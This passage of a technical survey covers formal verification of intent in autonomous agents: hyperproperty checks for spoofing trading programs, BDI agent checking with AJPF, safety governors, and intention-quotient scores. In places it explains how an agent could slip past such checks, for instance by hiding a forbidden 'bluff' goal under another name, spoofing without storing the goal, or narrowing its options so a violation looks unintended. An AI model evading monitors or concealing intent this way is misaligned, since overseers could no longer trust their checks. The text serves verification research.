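The operator W, "weak until", means that the left side holds at every position before the right side first becomes true, or for ever if the right side never does. With W, the formula detects the difference in orders before the price has moved. A formula that compared only runs in which i agrees for ever would ignore the pair of runs that reveals the spoofing, because when m is true the spoofer's order changes the price, and i soon differs between the two runs.

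### Checking two copies of the model

We can check either formula on the synchronous product of two copies of the model, in which both copies step together. The formula then becomes an ordinary LTL formula about a single run of the product, with separate labels for each copy.

The program that orders only if m has three states:

| State | Label | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| c0 | {m} | c1 |
| c1 | {m, order} | c1 |
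| c2 | ∅ | c2 |

Both c0 and c2 are initial states. Seven of the nine pairs of states are reachable. From the pair (c0, c2), one step leads to (c1, c2), where the first copy has a resting order and the second doesn't. The counterexample is therefore a pair of runs, which an engineer can compare to see what caused the difference.

If the model has n states, the combined model has up to n² pairs of states, so a model with a million states could produce a trillion pairs. The methods for large models may still help, because the checker is again solving an ordinary LTL problem.

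Both formulas also assume that the program makes the same choices whenever its inputs are the same. An honest program that sometimes orders at random would fail. To allow for this, we can require that for every run there is a run with the opposite value of m and the same orders:

∀π ∃π′. G((m_π ↔ ¬m_π′) ∧ (order_π ↔ order_π′)).

This has nearly the same form as noninference, one of the security properties Finkbeiner describes. It is generally harder to check, because the checker must find a matching run for each run instead of searching for one bad pair. Finkbeiner reports that a nondeterministic algorithm can check formulas with only "for every" using memory that grows logarithmically with the size of the model. With one change from "for every" to "there is", the problem becomes PSPACE-complete in the size of the model, and each further change increases the complexity exponentially.

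The formula is also too easy to satisfy. A program that orders 99% of the time when m is true and 1% of the time when m is false passes, because ordering and not ordering are both possible whether m is true or false. Detecting the difference in frequency requires comparing probabilities.

### What a difference between runs means

The comparison of runs is close to the counterfactual test in Ashton's 2022 version. Making m false makes it impossible to move the price by placing an order, and the formula checks whether the program then acts differently. But this tests for an intent to move the price, while the United States ban on spoofing concerns an intent to cancel. Replacing m with a fact meaning "the program can cancel its orders" would test for that instead, but the honest program that relies on withdrawing when the market turns would fail.

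A program can also have an innocent reason to respond to m. Displayed orders tend to move the price most when few other traders are active. The gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell is often wide at those times, so a program that earns this gap may trade only then. Another honest program might avoid ordering when m is true, because its own order would push the price against it. Both programs violate the requirement that orders don't depend on m.

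If the innocent reason is the width of the gap, the engineer can include it in i. The formula then compares the two runs only while their gaps are the same. This works only if the model contains runs with the same gap and different values of m, and that combination may be rare in a real market. Without such runs, the program passes without a real test.

The comparison can also miss spoofing. A program that constantly places and cancels orders, whether or not they move the price, satisfies the formula. A violation is a reason to investigate the program, and the pair of runs shows where to start.

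### Traps and deadlock

Ashton also wants an agent to plan ahead so that it never reaches a situation in which it can only break the law. Ashton says that such a situation is called "deadlock" in model checking, and that techniques exist for finding it. Baier and Katoen define deadlock differently, as a state in which the whole system has no next step although at least one component isn't finished. For example, two traffic lights may each wait for the other to change, so neither ever does.

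An agent that can only break the law still has a next step, so a search for deadlocks in Baier and Katoen's sense would miss this situation. The two meanings of "deadlock" coincide if we delete every unlawful step from the model, because a state with only unlawful steps then has no next state.

Suppose a trading program at q0 can accept an obligation, which leads to q1, or decline it, which leads to q4. If it accepts, the obligation falls due at q2, and the program can meet it only by an unlawful trade. The steps are

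q0→q1, q0→q4, q1→q2, q2→violation, q4→q4.

Deleting q2→violation leaves q2 without a next state. But q1 is also a trap, although its only step is lawful. To find every trap, the checker computes EG ¬violation by the removal method described earlier:

| Round | Remaining states | Removed in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | q0, q1, q2, q4 | |
| 1 | q0, q1, q4 | q2 |
| 2 | q0, q4 | q1 |
| 3 | q0, q4 | none |

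The remaining states form the safe region, where the program can obey the law forever. At q0, the program must decline the obligation, because accepting it leads out of the safe region.

The calculation assumes that the program chooses every step. If other traders choose some steps, a state is safe only if the program has an action that can lead only to safe states. Suppose another trader could force the obligation on the program at q4, adding the step q4→q1. After removing q2 and q1, the checker would also have to remove q4 and then q0, leaving no safe states.

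For a program with a fixed policy, the engineer doesn't need to search separately for traps, which are states from which every path leads to a violation. The formula G ¬violation, which means that the program never breaks the law, already fails if the program reaches a trap, because the run would go on to a violation. A policy that accepts the obligation produces the counterexample q0 q1 q2 violation, while a policy that declines it satisfies the formula. For this check, the engineer must leave the unlawful steps in the model, because deleting them would make the run stop at q2, before the violation.

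The safe region is useful while the policy is still open, for example during training. In the open model, G ¬violation fails simply because the program could accept the obligation. The safe region also shows which choices would avoid the violation.

Traps may also create a loophole in the definitions of intent. Direct intent requires free agency, so Ashton worries that an agent might deliberately narrow its future choices to one. At q2 the program has no alternative, so it doesn't directly intend the violation there. Ulterior intent doesn't close the loophole, because it also requires that the agent would intend the result at the later time. We can close it by judging the choice at q0, where the program could have declined the obligation. If it accepted in order to make the unlawful trade, it directly intended the violation. If it accepted for some other purpose, knowing that the violation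 was certain to follow, it obliquely intended the violation.

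## Checking agents whose intentions are written in their program

Some programs explicitly record their intentions. The best-known are BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agents. An engineer can label a BDI agent's states with its intentions by reading them from the program's memory.

### How a BDI agent works

The design draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people decide what to do. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) summarises the standard version, by Rao and Georgeff, in which an agent has four kinds of data:

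- Beliefs are facts the agent has stored about itself and its surroundings. They may be incomplete or wrong.
- Desires, or goals, are situations the agent is meant to bring about.
- Intentions are the goals it has committed to pursuing.
- Plans are recipes of actions for reaching goals.

Unlike desires, intentions may not conflict with one another. An order program could have the goals of buying now and of waiting for a lower price, but it could commit to only one of them.

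The agent runs in a cycle, which *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes roughly as follows:

1. Update the beliefs from sensors and messages.
2. Generate goals that fit the beliefs and current intentions.
3. Filter out the goals that the agent can't achieve. The rest become intentions.
4. Choose plans for the intentions and carry out their actions.

The interpreter, the software that runs the agent, uses the record of intentions to choose the next action, so the record is more than a comment that a programmer might forget to update.

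How much an engineer can read from the record depends on the programming language. In the agent language CAN, the interpreter deletes an intention whether it succeeds or fails, so later states don't show which happened. In *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021), Archibald, Calder and colleagues gave each task a status of pending, active, success or failure. They then checked a drone agent with 44 states and confirmed, for example, that a completed intention always leads to the status "success".

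### Checking the agent's own code

The first checkers for BDI programs translated them into other languages. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) translated programs in a version of the agent language AgentSpeak into Promela, so that SPIN could check them. *Verifying multi-agent programs by model checking* (2006) also describes a translation into Java, for checking with Java PathFinder. But a translation may not match the original program, especially if someone does part of it by hand.

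Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which Bordini, Dennis and colleagues presented in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, runs the agent's own code. It works with agent languages whose interpreters use a shared Java toolkit, and it runs the interpreter on a special Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try a different choice. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the ability to check agents this way as a reason for using BDI agents in robots. AJPF checks the robot's actual code before the robot runs it, so the check doesn't slow the robot down.

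AJPF's property language adds five operators to LTL:

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs |
| Goal f | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I f | f is one of its goals, and it has selected a plan for f |
| A f | the last action that changed the environment was this agent's action f |
| P f | f is true in the environment and available to the agent's sensors |

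AJPF's developers write the goal operator as G, but here G still means "always". Each operator applies only to a basic fact, so a formula can't express a belief about another agent's beliefs. The operator I is closest to direct intent in the legal definitions. None of the operators covers oblique intent, because the agent keeps no record of the side effects it foresees.

### A property that forbids an intention

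Suppose a firm rewrites the order program as a BDI agent. On a test exchange, the agent places orders that it plans to cancel, so the firm can see whether its surveillance software detects them. The agent must never do this on the real exchange. The belief "live" means the agent is connected to the real exchange.

| Trigger | Condition | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: trade | B live | Place an order and wait for a fill |
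| Goal: trade | ¬B live | Adopt the goal "bluff" |
| Goal: bluff | None | Place an order, wait for the price to move, cancel the order |

The firm's requirement is G ¬(B live ∧ I bluff).

To check it, the engineer first writes a verification environment, a small Java program that stands in for the exchange. Whenever the agent asks for information, this program decides at random whether to report "live". AJPF treats each random decision as a branch and explores both sides:

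1. The agent starts with the goal "trade" and asks for information.
2. If the environment reports "live", the agent selects the first plan. It has no goal called "bluff", so I bluff is false.
3. If the environment doesn't report "live", the agent adopts the goal "bluff" and selects the third plan. I bluff is now true, but B live is false, so the requirement still holds.
4. The agent places the order, and the environment decides again. On one branch it now reports "live". The agent still has the goal and the plan, so the requirement fails.

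In the counterexample, someone switches the connection to the real exchange while the agent is waiting to cancel. The agent checked ¬B live when it selected the second plan and never checked it again. The firm could prevent this by running a separate copy of the agent for each exchange. The engineer would then let the environment choose the value of "live" only at the start, and the check would pass. The result would depend on the connection never changing during a run.

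The check also depends on how the programmer named the goals. If the three actions for "bluff" were written directly into the second plan, the agent would behave the same way but would have no goal called "bluff". The formula I bluff would then always be false, and the requirement would hold even if the connection could change. Someone therefore has to read the plans and confirm that none contains the forbidden conduct under another name.

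### Choices rather than outcomes

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that the most important thing to verify is that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They replace the requirement G ¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with one about the agent's beliefs. In AJPF's language, one version is G ¬B bad, "the agent never believes that something bad is happening".

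Dennis and colleagues let the agent's sensors report anything, and write any assumption about the world into the formula being checked. This makes the check much easier, because the engineer doesn't have to model the physical world. Such a model would also contain many assumptions that its users might never notice.

The new requirement is weaker because an agent with no sensors for danger would satisfy G ¬B bad wherever it went. Dennis and colleagues state that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its effects on the world.

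### The search-and-rescue robots

Their first example is a robot searching for a person buried after an earthquake. The area is a three-by-three grid of squares, and the robot can detect the person only from the same square. It keeps choosing unchecked squares until it detects someone or believes the whole area is empty. The verification environment randomly determines whether the sensors report a person, so the checker covers every possible sequence of reports.

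Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to verify two properties of the searching robot without any assumptions about the world:

- G(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty)): the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty.
- (G ¬B human) → (F B at(0,0) ∧ … ∧ F B at(2,2)): if the robot never believes that it sees a person, it eventually believes that it has visited each of the nine squares.

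Neither property guarantees that the robot finds anyone. For that, they added three assumptions: the robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square, it believes it is in a square exactly when it really is, and the person never moves. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the robot never believes that it sees the person.
2. By the second property, it eventually believes that it is in the person's square.
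3. Its beliefs about its position are correct, so it really is there.
4. Its sensors are correct, so it believes that it sees the person, which contradicts step 1.

So the robot must at some point believe that it sees the person, and since its sensors are correct, the two are then in the same square. An automatic theorem prover confirmed the result for this grid. The proof fails if the person can move, because they might crawl into a square that the robot has already checked.

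A second robot lifts the rubble. Dennis and colleagues checked each robot separately, which keeps both state-space searches small. They showed that the searcher sends a message when it believes it has found someone, and that the lifter, after receiving such a message, eventually believes the person is free. If every message arrives, it follows that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that person is free.

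However, this lifter concluded that the person was free once it had moved some rubble, so its belief was weak evidence that anyone had been rescued. Another version keeps lifting until its sensors report that the rubble is clear. Nobody can prove that this lifter will ever believe the person is free, because the sensors may never report that. Dennis and colleagues instead verified a property about its intention:

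B human(x,y) → F(I free(human) ∨ B free(human)).

If the lifter believes there is a person at a certain position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. If we also assume that the lifter eventually believes the rubble is clear whenever it forms this intention, then a message from the searcher leads to the belief that the person is free.

### The cost of a check

Dennis and colleagues report checking times for another example, an agent that steers a satellite into position. The three checks below are for different properties, and the property being checked also affects the number of states.

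| Failures the sensors could report | States | Time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One thruster | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| Any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

The largest check with AJPF covered about 3.5 states per second. SPIN's largest search of the Remote Agent model in 1997 was more than 2,000 times as fast. AJPF is slow because it has to run the agent's actual code to produce each new state. Dennis and colleagues call improving its speed their most urgent problem, and they have tried exporting models from AJPF to faster checkers such as SPIN.

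Still, the checks found errors that simulation and testing had missed. For example, the agent had no suitable plan if a thruster broke again after a successful repair, or if news of a failure arrived after the agent had abandoned the manoeuvre. The programmers added plans for both cases.

Letting the sensors report anything can also cause false alarms. In a third example, an adaptive cruise control, the checker considered cases where the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time, though Dennis and colleagues point out that a broken sensor could report this. They verified G(A accelerate → B safe), which means the car accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. Other researchers had already proved that a formula for the safe distance prevents collisions. The two results can be combined if the car calculates "safe" correctly.

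### "Never kill a human"

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, objects that verifying intentions leaves out the hard part. He imagines a system with a component that can output only "good" or "bad". Developers could easily prove that the component always outputs "good", but the rest of the system would still determine what happens. He accepts that BDI verification is more useful than this, because the verified component makes decisions, but argues that it has the same gap between intentions and actions.

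Jilk's main example is the rule "never kill a human". Even if the system can reliably recognise humans, it still needs a definition of "kill", and no list of weapons, poisons and other methods will be complete. The rule "do not be the cause of a human's death" has the same problem, because "cause" would then need a definition. Jilk adds that an agent rewarded for killing someone would find a method its rules didn't cover.

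That last argument applies mainly to agents that can invent new methods, whereas the lifting robot can only choose among plans that a programmer wrote. But the argument about meaning applies to the robot too. It could intend to free the person but lift the wrong slab and crush them. Every property that Dennis and colleagues verified could still be true, because none of those properties covers what lifting rubble does to the person underneath.

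Jilk aims his criticism at general artificial intelligence and at claims of certainty. He grants that the approach can be useful in a "narrow and regulated domain", where people can list the possible actions and agree on what the important words mean. On an exchange, for example, "cancel" is a specific message with a specific effect, so an intention to cancel is easy to connect to an action. An intention to mislead other traders would be much harder to define, even on an exchange. A narrow domain helps most with rules whose terms have precise definitions.

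### A verified agent as a safety system

Jilk also considers a separate "governor" that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks any that break the rules. Developers would have to verify only the governor, even if the rest of the system kept learning. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) use a BDI agent in a similar role, to supervise a nuclear inspection robot whose navigation software they can't fully verify.

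The agent has one plan: if an obstacle is too close, send a stop command and add the belief "stopped". The original requirement was that the robot must stop immediately when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. AJPF has no "next" operator and can't handle explicit times, so the property became

G(B too_close → F B stopped).

AJPF confirmed the property, but the result is weak evidence that the robot stops. The agent itself adds the belief "stopped" right after sending the command, so the property could hold even if the brakes failed.

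The check may also have been vacuous. The verification environment printed in the paper sometimes reports "stopped" but never "too_close". If the researchers used it in that form, the agent never believed that an obstacle was too close, and the property would have held even if the agent's plan did nothing. The vacuity test described earlier would settle this, because G(B too_close → false) fails only if the agent sometimes believes that an obstacle is too close.

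Benjumea and colleagues proved that, in a model of the software connecting the agent to a robot's wheels, a stop request always replaces the navigation system's commands with zero speed. In laboratory tests, they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time it detected one within the safety distance. They caution that stopping isn't always safe, since the robot might stop next to a hazard.

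They also say their approach needs safety rules that engineers can state explicitly, which is often possible in nuclear work because operations are tightly constrained. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating the verified formulas into ordinary language so that people without formal training can check that the formulas match the requirements.

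These checks cover only the plans the agent has when it is checked. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that checking before deployment isn't enough for agents that learn, or for systems that new agents can join. She proposes that agents also check their own behaviour against temporal rules while they run and take corrective action when a rule fails, for example by replacing a faulty component. The designer still has to decide which rules to include. If an order program learned to place and cancel orders without storing a goal called "bluff", a rule against that goal would not detect the behaviour.

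## Estimating intent from what a policy does

An engineer can compare a program's policy with the alternatives even if the program stores no intentions. If the program cancels its orders almost as reliably as any program could, that is some evidence that it intends to cancel them. A probabilistic model checker can compute the probabilities needed for this comparison.

### Purposes as plans

An earlier version of the idea comes from research on privacy. Under HIPAA, a United States health privacy law, a hospital may use a patient's records without the patient's authorisation only for certain purposes, such as treatment and billing. An auditor enforcing this rule must decide what an action was for. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) argue that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving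 that purpose as well as possible.

One approach models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process in which each action earns a reward for serving a given purpose, and later rewards count for less. An optimal plan earns the highest expected total reward and contains no actions that the agent could drop without loss.

Their main example is a physician who takes an X-ray and can send the patient's record to a private practice that he owns. With probability 0.9, the X-ray shows the problem at once. Otherwise he needs his practice's test, which produces a diagnosis 80% of the time. An auditor who knows this can assess two different logs:

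- The X-ray was clear, but the physician sent the record anyway. Sending it only delayed the diagnosis, so no optimal plan for treatment includes that step. He has broken the rule.
- The X-ray was unclear, and he sent the record. An optimal plan for treatment includes that step, but he may have sent it for the fee. The audit is inconclusive.

An auditor can therefore prove that someone broke an "only for treatment" rule, but can hardly ever prove that they obeyed it. With a "not for profit" rule, the auditor can instead prove that a physician obeyed by showing that the log fits no optimal plan for profit, but a log that does fit one is inconclusive.

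In the inconclusive case, the physician's whole plan would not be optimal for profit by Tschantz and colleagues' own numbers, although they say it would be. Their model of profit includes a payment for every record he sends, so a physician who cared only about money would send the clear X-rays too. This difference would show in his full policy but not in the log of one unclear X-ray.

To test their definition, they surveyed people online about a hospital that shares records "only for the purpose of providing that patient with treatment". They analysed 187 responses, after excluding people who failed simple comprehension questions. When a case worker shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the plan was to cut costs and the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the case worker had not obeyed it.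 This supports the link between purposes and plans. However, they told respondents what the case worker was planning, so the results aren't evidence that an auditor can infer the plan from a log.

The definition is also very strict. A single suboptimal step rules out the purpose, whether a physician honestly misread a clear X-ray or wanted the fee.

### Scope of agency and intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, replace this all-or-nothing test with a score. They start from an event that has already happened, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and they assume that the investigator has the agent's policy and an accurate MDP of its surroundings. For each state, the checker computes three probabilities of reaching the event:

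- Pmax, the highest probability under any allowed policy
- Pmin, the lowest probability under any allowed policy
- Pπ, the probability under the agent's own policy

From these it calculates the scope of agency, σ, and the intention quotient, ρ:

σ = Pmax − Pmin

ρ = (Pπ − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

The scope of agency measures how much the agent's choices can affect the outcome. The intention quotient shows where the agent's policy falls between the one that best avoids the event (ρ = 0) and the one that best brings it about (ρ = 1). Here are the values for two invented states on the way to a collision:

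| State | Pmin | Pmax | Pπ | σ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |

In B, the car makes a collision as likely as it can. But the probability would have been at least 0.9 whatever the car did, so this is weak evidence about its aims. A method that doesn't use Pmin and Pmax can miss this. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) measures an agent's intention to fulfil a desire by the probability that it will do so from its current state. It estimates this probability from observed behaviour, so it doesn't need access to the agent's policy. But if we applied it to these states, B would score 0.95 and A only 0.8, although the car had far more control in A.

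For a trace, σ is the average over its states. The intention quotient is a weighted average, in which each state counts in proportion to its scope of agency. If the trace consists of A and B, then

σ = (0.8 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.425

ρ = (0.8 × 0.875 + 0.05 × 1) / (0.8 + 0.05) ≈ 0.88.

The verdict depends on thresholds that the investigator chooses. In their experiment, Cano Córdoba and colleagues require σ to be at least 0.5 for any verdict. If it is, a ρ of 0.75 or more is evidence of intentional behaviour, and a ρ of 0.25 or less is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In our example ρ is high enough, but σ is too low, so there is no verdict.

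The result can depend on where the trace begins and ends. If the investigator had left out B, σ would have been 0.8 and the verdict would have been "intentional". If the trace had also included the collision, where σ is 0 because the car can no longer change the outcome, the average would have dropped to 0.28. Investigators should therefore decide which states to include before seeing the scores.

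### The car and the pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated accident. A car approaches a crosswalk on a slippery stretch of road, and a parked truck blocks its view of a pedestrian. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, while the pedestrian moves at random but tends to use the crosswalk and avoid the car. The MDP has about 120,000 states. The comparison excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because such a car could avoid accidents by standing still on an empty road.

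On the original trace, ρ was 0.73 and σ was 0.18. The car had acted almost as badly as it could, but it had little influence over the outcome, so there was no verdict.

The next step is to ask what the same policy would do in similar situations where it has more control. The researchers generated these counterfactual scenarios by changing where the road was slippery, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. Each scenario still had to end in a collision. They added five at a time and averaged the scores:

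| Traces analysed | ρ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

After 21 traces, both scores had reached their thresholds, so the verdict was that the car showed evidence of intending to hit the pedestrian. The analysis took about five minutes. Because the investigator stops as soon as there is a verdict, a score close to a threshold could cross it by chance. Using a fixed number of scenarios would avoid this problem.

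The researchers then compared this car with two others. In his doctoral thesis, Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, explains how he designed all three:

| Design | Traces | ρ | σ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the end of the street, and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian completely | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
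| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

For the reckless car, the search reached its limit of 100 traces without a verdict. The car had enough control over the outcome, but ρ settled near 0.53, halfway between the two thresholds.

These scores match the designs, but Cano Córdoba wrote the agents and the original trace by hand to illustrate the method. He calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and says that a more thorough test would compare the scores with people's judgements of the same agents. The study therefore shows that the method can separate three agents built to be different, but not how well it works on agents that learned their behaviour.

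The published definition of a collision also contains a likely mistake. It counts a collision whenever the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it, so a car could be counted as hitting someone 50 metres ahead. The definition should probably say "and". If the code also used "or", the scores would measure something other than an intention to hit the pedestrian.

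### From reaching a state to temporal formulas

Choosing the event for the order program takes some care. Suppose an honest program withdraws an order only when the market turns against it, which happens to one order in ten, while a spoofer withdraws every order. Assume for simplicity that withdrawing always works and that every order left on the exchange is eventually filled.

If the event is "reach a state labelled cancelled", both programs score ρ = 1. The honest program keeps placing orders forever, so it eventually cancels one with probability 1. A program that never cancels has probability 0 of reaching that state, so Pmin is 0 and the honest program gets the maximum score.

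The event should concern a single order. The formula ¬filled U cancelled, checked from the moment when the program places the order, means that the order ends in a cancellation rather than a fill:

| Program | Pmin | Pmax | Pπ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Spoofer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spoofer that leaves one order in a thousand | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The score now separates the honest program from both spoofers, including the one in the last row, which would evade the stricter labelling rule considered earlier.

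Cano Córdoba and colleagues note that a checker can compute probabilities for formulas in a probabilistic version of LTL, but they define their two scores only for reaching a set of states. In his thesis, Cano Córdoba describes the event with a formula that combines labels using "and", "or" and "not", and he also adds scores for avoiding the event, which in LTL is G ¬event. Because the probabilities of reaching and avoiding the event add up to 1, the policy that is best at reaching it is the worst at avoiding it. The scope of agency is therefore the same in both cases, and the intention quotient for avoiding the event is 1 − ρ. For example, the cautious driver scores 0.14 for hitting the pedestrian and 0.86 for not hitting them.

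Neither version covers "until", but the definitions extend easily to any LTL formula, because a model checker can compute the formula's highest and lowest probabilities on an MDP and the ratio is then calculated in the same way.

The thesis also defines commitment to an event along a trace. An agent is committed if, from some point on, ρ stays high in every state where the event is neither almost impossible nor almost certain. An agent still counts as committed if it gives up on a hopeless goal or turns to something else once success is assured. This test could help assess ulterior intent, which requires the agent to be committed in advance.

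However, with this wording, every agent meets the definition on a trace that ends in the event. The event is certain in the last state, so any value of ρ satisfies the definition there, and that state alone counts as "from some point on". Even a driver who did everything possible to avoid a collision would be "committed" to it. For spoofing, we can repair the definition by requiring commitment from the moment the program places the order. The spoofer in the table then meets the definition with ρ = 1, while the honest program does not, with ρ = 0.1.

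### Side effects

A high score shows that the policy is good at bringing about the event, but the event may be a side effect of what the agent is trying to do. Suppose a program has to sell a large holding quickly because it needs the cash. The price falls with probability 0.9 if it sells everything at once and 0.1 if it sells slowly. The program sells at once, so for the event "the price falls", ρ is 1 and σ is 0.8. These scores count as evidence that the program intends the fall, although the fall costs it money. Counterfactual scenarios don't help if the program sells at once in all of them.

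Ward and colleagues' test gives a better answer here. The program would still sell at once if the price were going to fall anyway, so the fall isn't its reason for selling. A court might still find oblique intent if the program foresaw the fall as almost certain, but the intention quotient alone can't distinguish a program that wanted the fall from one that merely accepted it.

Cano Córdoba doesn't answer this objection directly, but he discusses recklessness. He argues that a driver who wants to hit a pedestrian waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable, while a reckless driver pays no attention to them. The reckless driver should therefore get a middling score, as the one in the experiment did. This argument works when an indifferent agent leaves the outcome largely to chance, but not for the sale, because the quickest way to raise cash is also the best way to push the price down.

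### Incompetence and long odds

An agent with bad aims can score low if it is bad at achieving them. In the MDP for the order program, withdrawing a resting order at once cancels it with probability 0.9, and each step of waiting adds a 0.3 chance that another trader accepts it first. Suppose a spoofer misjudges the market and waits four steps before withdrawing. It cancels its order with probability 0.7⁴ × 0.9, or about 0.22. Since Pmax is 0.9 and Pmin is 0, ρ is 0.24 when it places the order. This is below the 0.25 threshold, so the program shows evidence of *non-intentional* behaviour in this state, even though it intends to cancel every order.

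Cano Córdoba expects that an agent may fall short of the best policy because its training ended early, it is balancing several goals, or it trained in a slightly different environment. He argues that an agent with the intention should still be close to optimal, which is why the threshold is below 1. This is reasonable for small errors, but it does not catch the spoofer that waits too long. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch it would also catch honest programs that give an order four steps to be filled and then withdraw it.

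The plane owner's unreliable bomb raises a different difficulty. Planting it gives a 1.5% chance of an explosion and going shopping gives none, so ρ is 1, but σ is only 0.015, far too low for a verdict. Ashton's definition doesn't require an intended result to be likely. Counterfactual scenarios with a more reliable bomb would raise σ, and the owner would presumably plant that bomb too. But the investigator then reaches the right verdict here only by adding scenarios that differ greatly from the original.

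### What the agent believes

The MDP describes the world, but the agent may be wrong about it. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car whose camera confuses the numbers 30 and 80 on speed-limit signs. The car accelerates to 80 km/h in every 30 km/h zone, so it scores high for intentional speeding, although it is trying to drive as fast as the limit allows.

He replies that this car is "functionally equivalent" to one that speeds on purpose, because it makes the mistake every time and puts other road users in the same danger. He therefore claims only that the scores are evidence of intentional behaviour, not proof of what the agent intends.

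The reply is persuasive for deciding whether to take the car off the road, but less so if the rule itself depends on intent. Suppose a trading program withdraws its orders because faulty software keeps reporting that the market has turned. It would behave like a spoofer and get the same score, but the ban on spoofing covers only orders placed with an intent to cancel. To separate the two, an investigator would have to examine what the software was reporting when the program placed its orders.

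A mistaken belief can also hide an intent, as with the plane owner's fake bomb. In an accurate MDP of that case, σ is 0 and ρ is 0/0, which is undefined.

### Which policies to compare

Both scores depend on the set of allowed policies, so changing that set can change the verdict. In state A, where the probabilities were 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, the car's manufacturer might argue that the safest policies are unrealistically slow and should be excluded. If excluding them raises Pmin from 0.1 to 0.6, the intention quotient falls from 0.875 to 0.67 and the scope of agency from 0.8 to 0.3. A verdict of "intentional" based on that state then becomes "not enough evidence", although the car and the accident are unchanged.

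Some restriction is often necessary, as it was in the pedestrian study. For the order program, a regulator has to decide whether to compare it with programs that never withdraw an order, even in a crash. No sensible trader would use such programs, but excluding them raises Pmin and so lowers the scores of the programs that remain. The thesis also requires the allowed set to include the agent's own policy, because otherwise ρ could fall below 0 or rise above 1.

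Cano Córdoba and colleagues say that restricting the set of policies avoids unfair comparisons with unrealistic ones, but they give no general rule for deciding which policies are realistic. Cano Córdoba recommends that everyone involved agree on the thresholds beforehand and adapt them to the standard of proof, which is higher in a criminal trial than in most civil cases. The same advice makes sense for the allowed policies, because a party that could choose them after an accident could often determine the verdict.

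## Checking neural-network policies and language-model agents

An engineer can read a BDI agent's plans, but a neural network has no written plans. Training sets millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's output for any input. The engineer can run the network, but it contains no line of code that plans a cancellation.

Language models add a second difficulty because their input can be any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token messages. Koohestani (2025) notes in *AgentGuard* that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and that modern language models are too large to verify exhaustively.

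Engineers therefore check something smaller than the network: its choices in a finite model, the software around it, a plan written in advance, or statistics of its past behaviour.

### Querying a trained policy in every state

If the network's input is the state of a small MDP, the engineer can simply ask the network what it would do in each state. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, describe a tool that does this:

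1. Start at the MDP's initial state and ask the network which action it would take.
2. Add the states this action can lead to, with their probabilities, and ignore all other actions.
3. Repeat for each new state until no new states appear.

This produces the Markov chain for the network's policy, and Storm checks that chain against a PCTL formula. The method works for any type of network because it uses only the network's outputs. It can be repeated at any point during training.

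In one example, an agent has to cross a frozen lake to reach a frisbee. It moves in the direction it chooses only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. After 100,000 training runs, the agent still fell into the water with probability 0.18. Model checking also showed that it could fall in from only one square, where it chose to move left. In a stock-trading example, the policy could reach only 130 of the 14,760 states in the MDP, and the probability of reaching a state labelled "loss" was 0.

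Another example shows the limits of the method. Gross and colleagues used a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory to check an agent that has to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid.

| Grid | Steps in the full MDP | Steps in the policy's chain | Expected time until a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 118.6 million | 29.3 million | 471 |
| 11 × 11 | 212.0 million | 52.4 million | 546 |
| 12 × 12 | 359.8 million | 89.2 million | Check failed |

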